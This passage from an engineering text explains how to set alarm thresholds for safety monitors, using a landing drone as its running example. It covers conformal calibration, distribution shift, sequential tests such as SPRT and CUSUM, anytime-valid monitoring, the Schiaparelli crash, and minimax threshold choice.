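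The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so the true miss rate for the set they have may be higher or lower. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the formula for this spread. With 199 hazards and the 10th smallest score as the threshold, the true miss rate lies between 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 5% for about 46% of them. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5%, the team would have to use the 5th smallest score. Similarly, a 1% cap requires 99 unsafe sites to hold on average and 299 to hold with 95% confidence.

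*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applied the rank rule to two publicly available detectors that look for fire and smoke in camera images. At a common fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy split 4,306 images into random halves 200 times, fitting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. For a 5% cap on misses, the typical threshold was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other, and both met the cap on average. False alarms stayed between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and how it combined evidence within an image. Tightening the cap to 1% raised them to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The threshold had to fall very low to catch images that contained only a distant fire or a thin plume. In a few of these, the detector had found nothing,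 so no threshold above zero could have helped.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares an F1 threshold with a conformal one on the same monitor, which judges from images whether a simulated car has reached a target. The F1 threshold had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.87. The conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 but lowered precision to 0.79, a trade-off that would suit most safety triggers.

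### Why capping misses takes examples of hazards

Many robot teams calibrate on successful runs because failures are scarce. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for two-armed robots that sets its threshold at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs. The rank argument shows that this threshold caps the false-alarm rate as long as wear, sensor drift or a new environment doesn't change the scores. The threshold doesn't limit the rate of missed hazards, because the calculation doesn't use hazard scores.

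With few runs, the false alarm rate depends heavily on which ranked score sets the threshold. Suppose a team has 20 normal flights and sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, expecting 5% false alarms. A new normal flight will exceed that score with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. Only the highest of the 20 scores brings the rate below 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which covers another robot failure detector, uses the percentile without this correction, so it treats its stated error level as approximate.

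Setting a threshold that limits missed hazards requires scores from hazards. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses such scores to limit misses in warning systems for cars and robots. It gives false alarms lower priority, on the grounds that an unnecessary warning might only be an inconvenience. That priority is reasonable for a warning light, but not when a false alarm can trigger a fallback that destroys the vehicle, as happened on Hakuto-R Mission 1.

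*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a warning system on recorded error states to cap its miss rate. It multiplies that cap by the share of runs that become unsafe, as in the drone's accident budget, to bound how often the robot fails without warning.

The hazards in the calibration set can come from simulation, deliberate tests or past accidents, but the cap holds only for hazards from the same source and in the same mix. Sandireddy's detectors met the 5% cap overall and caught nearly all images that showed both fire and smoke, but they missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images that showed only smoke. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would receive more of the images that the detectors miss most often.

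### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The designer also has to decide what counts as a hazard when labelling the calibration set. A hazard could be a case that is unlike the training data or a case that the system gets wrong. Dang and colleagues chose the second definition, partly because "unlike the training data" is hard to define.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show that unfamiliar behavior can still be safe, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Under many of these settings, the cart's movements became very unlikely given the training data, but the controller kept the pole upright. A trigger fitted to detect unfamiliar movements would have stopped a system that was working.

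Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors also favour different scores. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at predicting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing both abilities together, since a classifier in use will meet unfamiliar inputs and also make mistakes on familiar ones. For a safety trigger, the best label is the harm itself, such as a drone tipping over, if the team can get enough examples.

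A team whose monitor measures only how unfamiliar new data is can still base its threshold on the model's errors. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, does this for SafeML, a monitor that compares batches of new data with a sample of the training data. The paper sets the initial threshold at the measured distance between that sample and the cases the model misclassified. It also calculates how many new cases the monitor must collect before the comparison is reliable. A drone over an unsurveyed site may have to decide before it has collected that many.

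### Fitting a threshold without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of what the calibration set should contain. They built 24 monitors from three collections of pictures, two neural networks and four scoring methods, and tested each against nine threats. Three threats were pictures of things the network had never learned to recognise, three were distortions (changed brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were adversarial attacks, which alter a picture slightly to cause a mistake.

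For each threat, they fitted the threshold on four sets: familiar pictures alone, and familiar pictures plus examples of that threat, of the other eight threats, or of all nine. They used two fitting measures, rebalanced F1 and the g-mean, and obtained 1,728 results.

Thresholds worked best when the calibration set combined familiar pictures with the threat the monitor would face. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse. Once those eight were in the set, including the right one made no measurable difference, because its examples made up too little of the set. For a designer who doesn't know the threat, the best choice was to fit the threshold on familiar pictures alone, using the g-mean. The familiar pictures still provided errors to learn from, because the networks misclassified between 7% and 27% of them.

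Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixed pool of threats spreads the scores too widely. A brightened picture can get an unusual score even though the network classifies it correctly, and an attacked picture can get a normal score even though the network misclassifies it. A threshold that suits the whole pool may therefore not suit any one threat. They illustrate this with a single example, and their statistics compare only rankings, which show which calibration set tends to perform better but not by how much.

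They also suggested that threats chosen to resemble the expected ones might help more than a random pool. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested a version of this idea on robot arms. They repeated tasks with added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, to imitate changes the robots might meet in use. Adding these runs to the calibration set without retraining the detector raised average F1 in all four test settings, but by 0.04 at most. The largest gain, from 0.41 to 0.45, was on a real arm, where also training the detector on the new runs raised F1 to 0.54. Even then, the score was still below the 0.73 that a detector would have got by always predicting failure, because failures were common in that setting.

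### When the same score comes to mean more danger

A conformal threshold's cap on the miss rate still holds if unsafe sites become more common but otherwise look the same. A new mix of hazards can push the miss rate above the cap, as with the smoke images. The problem is most serious when the relation between the score and the danger changes.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies this problem in simulated electricity grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. The full calculation is too slow to repeat for every line after every control action, so operators use a fast approximation to give each possible outage a danger score, and skip the full calculation for outages that score below a threshold. Some skipped outages may in fact overload a line,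 and Manoharan limited the share of skipped outages that would do so to 15%.

Manoharan fitted a fixed threshold to historical data and then increased the load on the grid. The threshold stayed within the limit on one of three test grids. On the other two, the share of skipped outages that would have overloaded a line reached between 50% and 86%. The approximation became unreliable under heavy load, so outages that scored as safe were now dangerous.

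A threshold that adapted to observed outcomes did better but still broke the limit on the same two grids. On the largest grid, under heavy load, the score predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that would all have caused one. No threshold on that score could have separated them from safe outages, and the adaptive version couldn't get the share of dangerous outages below about 50%. Adding a 10% safety margin didn't help either. In a related test on the same grid, 33.5% of the outages that passed the standard screen were dangerous without the margin and 33.6% with it.

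Mahato and Ren found a milder loss of the same kind. They trained their classifier on partly covered images, and when they shifted the camera image instead, its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689, a loss of separation that moving the threshold cannot restore.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the designer knows how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that will be more common in use. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, which is the share of that kind of case in use divided by its share in the calibration set. Suppose the drone team has 200 unsafe sites in its calibration set, 40 with mud and 160 with steep slopes, and is sending the drone to a region where 60% of unsafe sites are muddy. Muddy sites make up 20% of the calibration set, so each gets a weight of 3, and each steep site gets a weight of 0.5. The team then sets the threshold so that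 the sites below it carry about 5% of the total weight.

Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative. A standard estimate of the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, and by this measure the 200 weighted sites are equivalent to about 100 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require larger calibration sets, and that capping the ratios reduces the variability but generally biases the result. Reweighting also can't adjust the threshold for snow if the calibration set has no unsafe sites with snow.

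The designer therefore has to know the ratios, and muddy sites in the new region must produce the same scores as muddy sites in the old one. Reweighting wasn't an option on the power grid, because nobody could specify beforehand how a new controller would change the operating conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) covers a more favourable case, in which only an agent's own behaviour changes. The software can compute how much more often a new version of the agent would take each action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond. If the surroundings change as well, the team may need to recalibrate.

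### Limiting the size of the shift

A team that doesn't know the new conditions may still be willing to say how different they could be. One measure is total variation distance, the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between two sets of conditions. If the team assumes a distance of at most 3 percentage points, a threshold that misses 2% of hazards in the old conditions will miss at most 5% in the new ones. With 199 unsafe sites, the team would use the 4th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 10th. If the distance could be 5 points or more, this method can guarantee a 5% cap only if the drone diverts every time.

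The assumed limit is hard to justify for conditions that nobody has seen. Lin and colleagues tried a method of this type on two simulated racing cars, with a target error rate of 10%. They assumed a distance of 0.08 for one car and 0.03 for the other, but the distances they then estimated were above 0.10 in every setting. With distances that large, the method could not have guaranteed the target whatever distance they had assumed.

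### Adapting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold from experience. The software keeps a working error level and updates it after each outcome:

new level = old level + step size × (target − error).

The error is 1 if the last prediction interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. Lin and colleagues used a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005. A failure then lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one failure, so the long-run failure rate settles at 10% no matter how conditions change.

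That period can be too long to be useful. With these settings, the guarantee allows the average failure rate over T steps to exceed the target by up to 21/T. Over 200 steps, the maximum run length in the first racing test, it allows failures in up to 20.5% of steps. It also limits only the average, so the failures could all happen at the most dangerous corner.

In the first test, a one-tenth-scale car drove through corridors using a laser scanner, and in the second a race car shared a track with other vehicles. A model predicted each car's path over the next five steps. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted clearance, minus a safety margin, was too small. The table gives recall and precision for the harshest version of each change in conditions.

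| Change in conditions | Fixed margin | Margin for a limited shift | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retrained path model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 laser readings missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Noise added to laser readings | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

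The adaptive margin improved recall in two of the three settings but lowered precision. When laser readings were missing, it caught no more collisions than the fixed margin. Retraining the path model on data from the new conditions raised recall there from 0.56 to 0.94. As on the power grid, the prediction behind the score was the bigger problem. The margin for a limited shift had the lowest recall in every row, even though it is supposed to be more cautious.

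Adaptation also depends on observing outcomes. The racing monitor received the true clearance five steps later, whether or not it had raised an alarm. If the drone diverts, the diversion provides no data on whether the site was safe. If it lands on unsafe ground, the drone may be lost, though the outcome could still be used to adjust the threshold for the rest of a fleet.

Other recent tests suggest that adaptation works better for gradual drift than for a move to new conditions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports results for language models that can decline to answer. Under gradual drift, fixed thresholds missed their error target in 15 of 25 settings, while adaptive ones missed it in 1. When the thresholds came from one dataset and the questions from another, both kinds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The runs that met it did so by declining nearly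 every question.

*CoCoNav* (2026) studied robots moving through crowds. When conditions changed, the adaptive safety margin repeatedly became infinite, which makes it impossible for a robot to plan a path around people. Two methods that kept the margin finite completed every run. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) used a neural network to estimate the margin as the robot moved. The network's estimates were imperfect, and the robot did not exactly meet its 99% safety target.

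### Taking fresh samples from the new conditions

The most reliable remedy is to label new cases from the conditions in which the system is operating, as Manoharan did for the grids. At each control decision, the software picks possible outages at random and runs the full calculation on them. It then finds a threshold below which, with 90% confidence, at most 15% of outages are dangerous. Because the sample comes from the grid's current state, the guarantee doesn't depend on historical data. If the approximation is poor, the software runs more full calculations, but the guarantee still holds.

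On all three grids, at most 1.2% of the outages that the software left unchecked were dangerous, and the method avoided between 29% and 75% of the full calculations. On the one grid where the fixed threshold had held, Manoharan also replaced the controller with one that minimised cost without regard to outages. With a threshold fitted under the old controller, 16.6% of unchecked outages were dangerous, just over the limit. Fresh samples reduced this to 4.3%, but the software had to run 84% of the full calculations.

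This remedy requires a way to find the right answer for each sampled case in time. On one of the grids, a full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds. A sample of 15 cases with no dangerous ones is enough to support a limit of 15% with 90% confidence, and a sample of 45 is enough for 5%. The drone's operator needs a limit of one in 1,000 or lower, which, as with checking calibrated probabilities, takes thousands of inspections with no unsafe sites. A ground team could inspect 45 sites before the drone starts work in a new region. That would probably reveal a failure as bad as the ones on the two grids, but it couldn't confirm a rate as low as the operator needs.

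The samples should also come from the system with its final threshold in place, since a new threshold can change the conditions. Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car overtaking on a two-way road, with a learned safety controller that took over when the predicted safety margin was too small. They collected data with one takeover threshold, then used conformal calibration to make the takeover more cautious. Of five versions of the controller, the one with the most added caution crashed or left the road in 22% of 50 runs, compared with 2% for the one with the least. Without a safety controller, the rate was 46%.

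Tabbara and colleagues think that taking over earlier put the controller in situations it had rarely met in training. The five versions also differed in how well they had learned the task, so caution may not fully explain the result. The team's solution is to fix the threshold, run a new set of simulations with it and count the failures. Even 50 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

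## Setting thresholds for evidence that builds up over time

A drone can take many readings of the same ground before it has to commit to landing. Each extra reading makes the decision more accurate but uses up time that the fallback may need. A trigger based on repeated readings therefore needs a threshold that accounts for how often the system checks them and how long it can wait.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

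Suppose the drone compares its score with a threshold ten times a second, and the score for a safe site exceeds the threshold in 0.1% of checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 seconds over safe ground is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in software that follows objects through video. Readings a tenth of a second apart are usually similar, so the drone's actual chance of a false alarm is lower, but the designer rarely knows by how much.

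Adding up the readings works much better than raising the threshold, which makes hazards harder to detect. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% over all 1,000 checks, the designer can allow only about a one-in-a-million chance per check. For normally distributed readings, that moves the threshold from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations above the safe average. If a hazard raised the average reading by one standard deviation, about one reading in 11,000 would exceed the new threshold, compared with one in 55 before.

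### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out a test that keeps taking readings until the evidence is strong enough either way. After each reading, the software adds the natural logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) to a running total. The drone diverts if the total reaches an upper bound, lands if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise takes another reading.

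Suppose the readings average 0 at safe sites and 1 at unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. The log likelihood ratio for a reading of x is then x − 0.5. On average, the total rises by 0.5 per reading at an unsafe site and falls by 0.5 at a safe one.

The bounds follow from the error rates the designer will accept. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a missed hazard, and suppose the total always stops exactly on a bound. If the likelihood ratio at the upper bound is A, every sequence of readings that ends there is A times as probable at an unsafe site as at a safe one. Unsafe sites end there with probability 1 − β and safe sites with probability α, so 1 − β = Aα. The same argument at the lower bound, where the ratio is B, gives β = B(1 − α). The software therefore stops when the total reaches

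ln((1 − β)/α) or ln(β/(1 − α)).

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the bounds are 6.86 and −2.99.

Wald's identity gives the average number of readings needed to reach a decision, and *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) uses it for the same purpose. It states that the average total at stopping equals the average change per reading times the average number of readings. At an unsafe site, the total ends at 6.86 with probability 95% and at −2.99 with probability 5%, so it averages 6.36. Dividing by the average change per reading, 0.5, gives about 13 readings. At a safe site, the total nearly always ends at −2.99, which takes about 6 readings. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 23 to reach the same error rates.

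In practice the total usually jumps a little past a bound, so the formulas above don't strictly guarantee either error rate (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). The false-alarm rate can't exceed α/(1 − β), or 0.105%, so the possible excess is tiny here. A designer who needs the strict guarantee can set the bounds at ln(1/α) and ln β, which are 6.91 and −3.00.

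It matters more whether these error rates suit the drone. With the costs and base rate used earlier, the average loss per landing decision is almost exactly α + β, or 0.051, and missed hazards account for 98% of it. Setting both error rates to 1% moves the bounds to 4.60 and −4.60 and reduces the loss to 0.02. The test then takes about nine readings on average at either kind of site. If the drone always took nine readings and averaged them, its errors would match those of the single score used earlier, which had a loss of 0.13 at its best threshold. The sequential test does better because it takes fewer readings in clear cases and more in doubtful ones.

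These figures depend on knowing how much a hazard raises the readings. If an unsafe site raises the average reading by only half a standard deviation, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the drone lands on about half of such sites instead of 1%. Correlated readings also cause errors. If the camera delivers every frame twice and the software counts both, each error rate rises from 1% to about 9%. The designer also has to choose whether to presume danger or safety if time runs out before the total reaches either bound.

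### CUSUM for a hazard that starts later

Wald's test assumes that conditions stay the same throughout, but a rotor fault can start mid-flight. If the software added up log likelihood ratios over 1,000 normal readings, the total would be about −500. A fault that added 0.5 per reading would then need another 1,000 readings just to bring the total back to zero.

CUSUM avoids this because it resets a negative total to zero. The trigger fires when the total reaches a threshold h. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the software again adds the log likelihood ratio, x − 0.5, for each reading x. The allowance it subtracts, 0.5, is half the shift.

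*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h readings on the average time to a false alarm, which can be used to choose the threshold h. Setting h to 6.91 makes that average at least 1,000 readings. The average delay in detecting the fault is roughly h divided by the average evidence per reading, or 14 readings.

When false alarms are rare, no method can detect a change much faster than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language model text, explains why. To average γ readings between false alarms, a detector has to collect about ln γ units of evidence before it fires, and each reading supplies a limited amount. Veeravalli and Banerjee report the stronger result that, for independent readings and a known change, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given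 false alarm rate.

If false alarms are 1,000 readings apart on average, a flight of 1,000 readings has about a 63% chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to 0.1% requires an average of about a million readings between false alarms. The threshold h must then be 13.8, which gives a delay of about 28 readings, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay.

Weak hazards take much longer to detect, because the evidence per reading is proportional to the square of the shift. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. Readers can't see the change in the plot, and a related method takes about 500 readings to detect it. The optimality result also doesn't cover faults that look different from the one the designer assumed, which may be why CUSUM did no better than chance in the simulated lunar lander tests.

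### Persistence rules

A simpler rule fires only when at least k of the last n readings exceed a threshold. Suppose the rule requires three of five, and 1% of normal readings exceed the threshold. If readings are independent, the chance that at least three of any given five normal readings exceed it is about 0.001%. If a hazard raises each reading's chance of exceeding the threshold to 80%, the rule fires within five readings 94% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 33%.

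A persistence rule is easy to explain, and it ignores a single wild reading, such as one from a loose connector. A reading 20 standard deviations too high would set off CUSUM at once, unless the designer capped how much one reading could add. But a persistence rule wastes information, because it treats a reading just above the threshold the same as one far above it. A rule that fires after three readings in a row above 1.5 standard deviations raises a false alarm about once every 3,600 readings and takes 48 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM with h = 6.91 detects the same shift in 14 readings on average, and by a standard approximation it raises a false alarm about once every 6,400 readings.

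The designer should choose k and n based on how long real disturbances last. Half a second of sun glare can push five camera frames in a row over the threshold. The 0.001% figure would not apply in that case, because it assumes independent readings.

### The loss of Schiaparelli

Persistence settings can also control how long a warning stays on after it starts. One such setting contributed to the loss of Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander that crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of ESA's inquiry. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show it had reached its limit. While the flag was on, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was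 swinging back and forth.

The project believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it stayed on for about a second, according to the headline of *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch*. As a result, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong. At that rate, 15 milliseconds would have caused an error of only about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

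The software also had a time limit for disagreement between the radar altimeter and the inertial estimate, which disagreed because the estimated orientation was wrong. After more than five seconds of disagreement, the software accepted the radar anyway. Its designers had intended this because the lander could not land without radar. Combining correct radar distances with the wrong orientation gave a negative altitude, so the software released the parachute, ran the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off about 3.7 km up. The lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

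Hakuto-R Mission 1's software permanently rejected a working rangefinder, while Schiaparelli's software accepted a working radar after a delay. Neither design allowed for an error in the inertial estimate. Changing the five-second limit alone would not have corrected Schiaparelli's orientation. Tolker-Nielsen recommends direct checks on the result, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop of 3.7 km in one second.

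The flag setting was one of four root causes. The engineers had underestimated the parachute's motion, so they did not plan for the sensor reaching its limit, even though their simulations had shown that rotation above 150 degrees a second was possible. Nobody recorded the flag's duration when accepting the sensor, and nobody tested after delivery how the sensor behaved at its limit. A bench test could have revealed the wrong setting even without a better model of the parachute.

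### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. The software keeps a score that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. At each step it multiplies the score by a factor that, when nothing is wrong, averages at most 1 given everything observed so far. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) notes that the score can then rise and fall but can't grow on average. The trigger fires if the score reaches 1/α, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

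The reason is easiest to see with a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, plays games that are never in their favour, and quits on reaching 1,000 dollars. The gambler's average wealth can't exceed 1 dollar. The chance of reaching 1,000 dollars is therefore at most 0.1%, because if it were higher, those wins alone would push the average above 1 dollar. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

Wald's likelihood ratio is a score of this kind. If the drone uses only the upper bound, 1/α = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm over safe ground is at most 0.1% for a flight of any length. Detecting a hazard takes about 14 readings if it is present from the start, and longer if it starts later, because the score shrinks during normal flight.

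The guarantee requires an accurate description of normal conditions. Suppose safe ground in a new region gives readings that average 0.6 instead of 0. The logarithm of the score rises by 0.1 per reading, and the drone raises a false alarm after about 70 readings on average. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) addresses this by requiring the limit to hold for every process that a deliberately broad model allows. A broader model protects against more such changes, but it also makes some hazards look normal.

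### A monitor for learned barrier certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu et al., 2026) applies the method to a common kind of safety guarantee. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. By the gambler's argument, a system that starts at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But when software learns the function from data, the number may rise on average, especially in new conditions.

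The monitor tests for such a rise. At each step it multiplies its score by

1 + bet × (change in the certificate's value).

The method sets the bet using only earlier changes, raising it when the value has been climbing steadily and setting it to zero when recent changes add up to a fall. It also caps the bet so that the score can't go negative. If the value rises by 0.02 and the bet is 5, the score grows by 10%. At that rate, the score would take 32 steps to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms.

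Cao and colleagues first tested two simulated systems with valid certificates, running each 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. With a 5% limit and a constant threshold, false alarms occurred in at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting state.

They then tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a learned model. They introduced six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant sideways push, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. They limited false alarms to 10% and also tried thresholds that changed during the run. Starting with a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but raises the limit to about 27%.

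| Threshold on the score | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace | Faulty runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 | 12 of 180 |
| Rises from about 4 to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 | 10 of 180 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 | 10 of 180 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 | 12 of 180 |

The setting that reduced unsafe runs the most, from 83 to 19, has the weakest limit on false alarms. With the constant threshold, the monitor failed to prevent nearly half of the unsafe runs. None of the 30 runs without faults set off an alarm at any setting, but 30 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. Correcting the arm's commands with data from the faulty runs helped more than stopping the arm. With correction at the most sensitive setting, only 1 of the 180 runs left the workspace, and 101 completed the task.

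The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. A false alarm here means one raised while the certificate is valid, which is different from one raised when it would have been safe to continue. In another test, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid. The monitor raised alarms in 47% of a million runs, although none of those runs became unsafe. These alarms correctly detected the invalid certificate, but all of them would be false alarms if the monitor were used to detect unsafe runs.

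The score also restarts with every run, so a 0.1% false-alarm limit per flight allows up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent flights. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the runs, which raises each threshold and can make hazards harder to detect.

### Leaving enough time for the fallback

A trigger is useful only if it fires early enough for the fallback to finish before harm occurs. Suppose the drone takes ten readings a second, a fault starts six seconds before touchdown, and climbing away takes three seconds. The alarm must then come within three seconds of the fault. CUSUM with h = 13.8 detects the fault after 2.8 seconds on average, but detection times vary, and roughly a third of the alarms would come too late. For 95% of alarms to come in time, the fault would have to start about eight seconds before touchdown.

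Lowering the threshold enough to allow ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about half a second, or fewer than five readings. A sensor whose readings shift twice as much under the fault would cut the average delay from 28 readings to about 7. The drone could also descend more slowly, which would give it more readings before touchdown and more time to climb away.

In the robot-arm tests, half of the warnings at the monitor's most sensitive setting came at least 52 steps before the arm would have left the workspace. At 20 steps a second, that is 2.6 seconds, enough time to brake but probably not to ask a person for help. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence to raise an alarm. The designer can catch hazards that fast by adding a second trigger that fires on a single extreme reading. If each trigger has at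 most a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per flight, the two together have at most a 0.1% chance.

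## Deciding how pessimistic the assumptions should be

The drone's thresholds so far come from best estimates of the base rate, the costs and the sensor's quality. For conditions nobody has seen, a designer may set one of these inputs worse than its best estimate. This prevents missed hazards if conditions turn out bad, but causes needless diversions if they don't. The designer has to decide both how much pessimism to add and where to add it, because several people working on the same threshold may each add some without telling the others.

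### Where pessimism can enter

The table starts from the drone's base case and makes one assumption worse at a time.

| Assumption | Best estimate | Pessimistic value | Score threshold | Safe sites diverted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of unsafe sites | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.73 | 23% |
| Gap between average safe and unsafe scores | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Loss from an unsafe landing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 23% |
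| Share of the loss that diverting prevents | All | Half | 1.73 | 4% |
| The threshold itself | 1.50 | 0.5 lower | 1.00 | 16% |
| Default when there is no score | Land | Divert | 1.50 | 7%, plus every site without a score |

Pessimism about the fallback raises the threshold, so assuming the worst about every input partly cancels the caution gained from the other assumptions. Pessimism about a sensor can also reduce caution. In satellite work, for example, greater uncertainty about position can lower the computed probability of a collision.

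The default matters when the camera fails and the drone has to rely on the base rate alone. In the base case, landing blind loses 1 unit on average, the same as diverting, so the two defaults are equally good. Where one site in 100 is unsafe, landing blind loses 10 units on average, so diverting is better. Diverting is also better if whatever blocks the camera makes the ground less safe, as heavy rain does.

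Satellite operators face the same choice when tracking data are poor. NASA's conjunction assessment programme, which assesses close approaches between objects in orbit, presumes a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision, currently a computed probability above 1 in 10,000. Some researchers want operators to presume a collision until good data show a miss, but Hejduk and Snow (2024) defend NASA's default in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*. They ask how operators could design a manoeuvre from suspect data and be sure that it made the satellite safer. The drone is in a better position because it diverts to a known site, which works however little is known about the new one.

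### Three rules for choosing the threshold

Suppose the designer worries about one bad case, a wet season in which one site in 100 is unsafe and the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe sites falls from 3 to 2. The table gives the average loss per landing decision for four thresholds. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any threshold achieves in the same conditions.

| Score threshold | How the designer might arrive at it | Loss, base case | Loss, bad case | Regret, base case | Regret, bad case |
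|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Lowest expected loss if the bad case can't happen | 0.13 | 3.15 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 0.91 | Lowest expected loss if the bad case has a 10% chance | 0.20 | 1.57 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 0.43 | Smallest worst regret | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.16 | Smallest worst loss | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 |

To minimise expected loss, the designer needs a probability for the bad case. Consider first a straight choice between 1.50 and −0.16. The lower threshold costs 0.43 more in the base case and saves 2.44 in the bad one, so it pays if

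2.44q > 0.43(1 − q),

where q is the probability of the bad case. That works out at about 15%. But the designer isn't limited to those two thresholds. If q is 15%, each of them loses nearly 0.6 on average, and a threshold of 0.75 loses about 0.4. The best threshold moves gradually, from 1.42 if the bad case has a 1% chance to 1.15 at 5% and 0.91 at 10%.

Many designers will say they have no idea what q is. For that situation, Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied the minimax rule (called maximin when outcomes are counted as gains). The designer finds the highest loss each threshold could cause in any of the listed conditions, then picks the threshold with the lowest such loss. For the drone, the bad case has the higher loss at every threshold worth considering, so the rule gives −0.16, the best threshold for that case. The drone then diverts from 56% of safe sites, whatever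 the season.

Wald called minimax a reasonable solution, in general, when the probabilities of the possible conditions don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. He also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule minimises expected loss for one particular set of probabilities, called "least favorable". For the drone, this set gives the bad case a probability of 100%. A designer who uses minimax because q is unknown therefore chooses the same threshold as one who is certain of the bad case.

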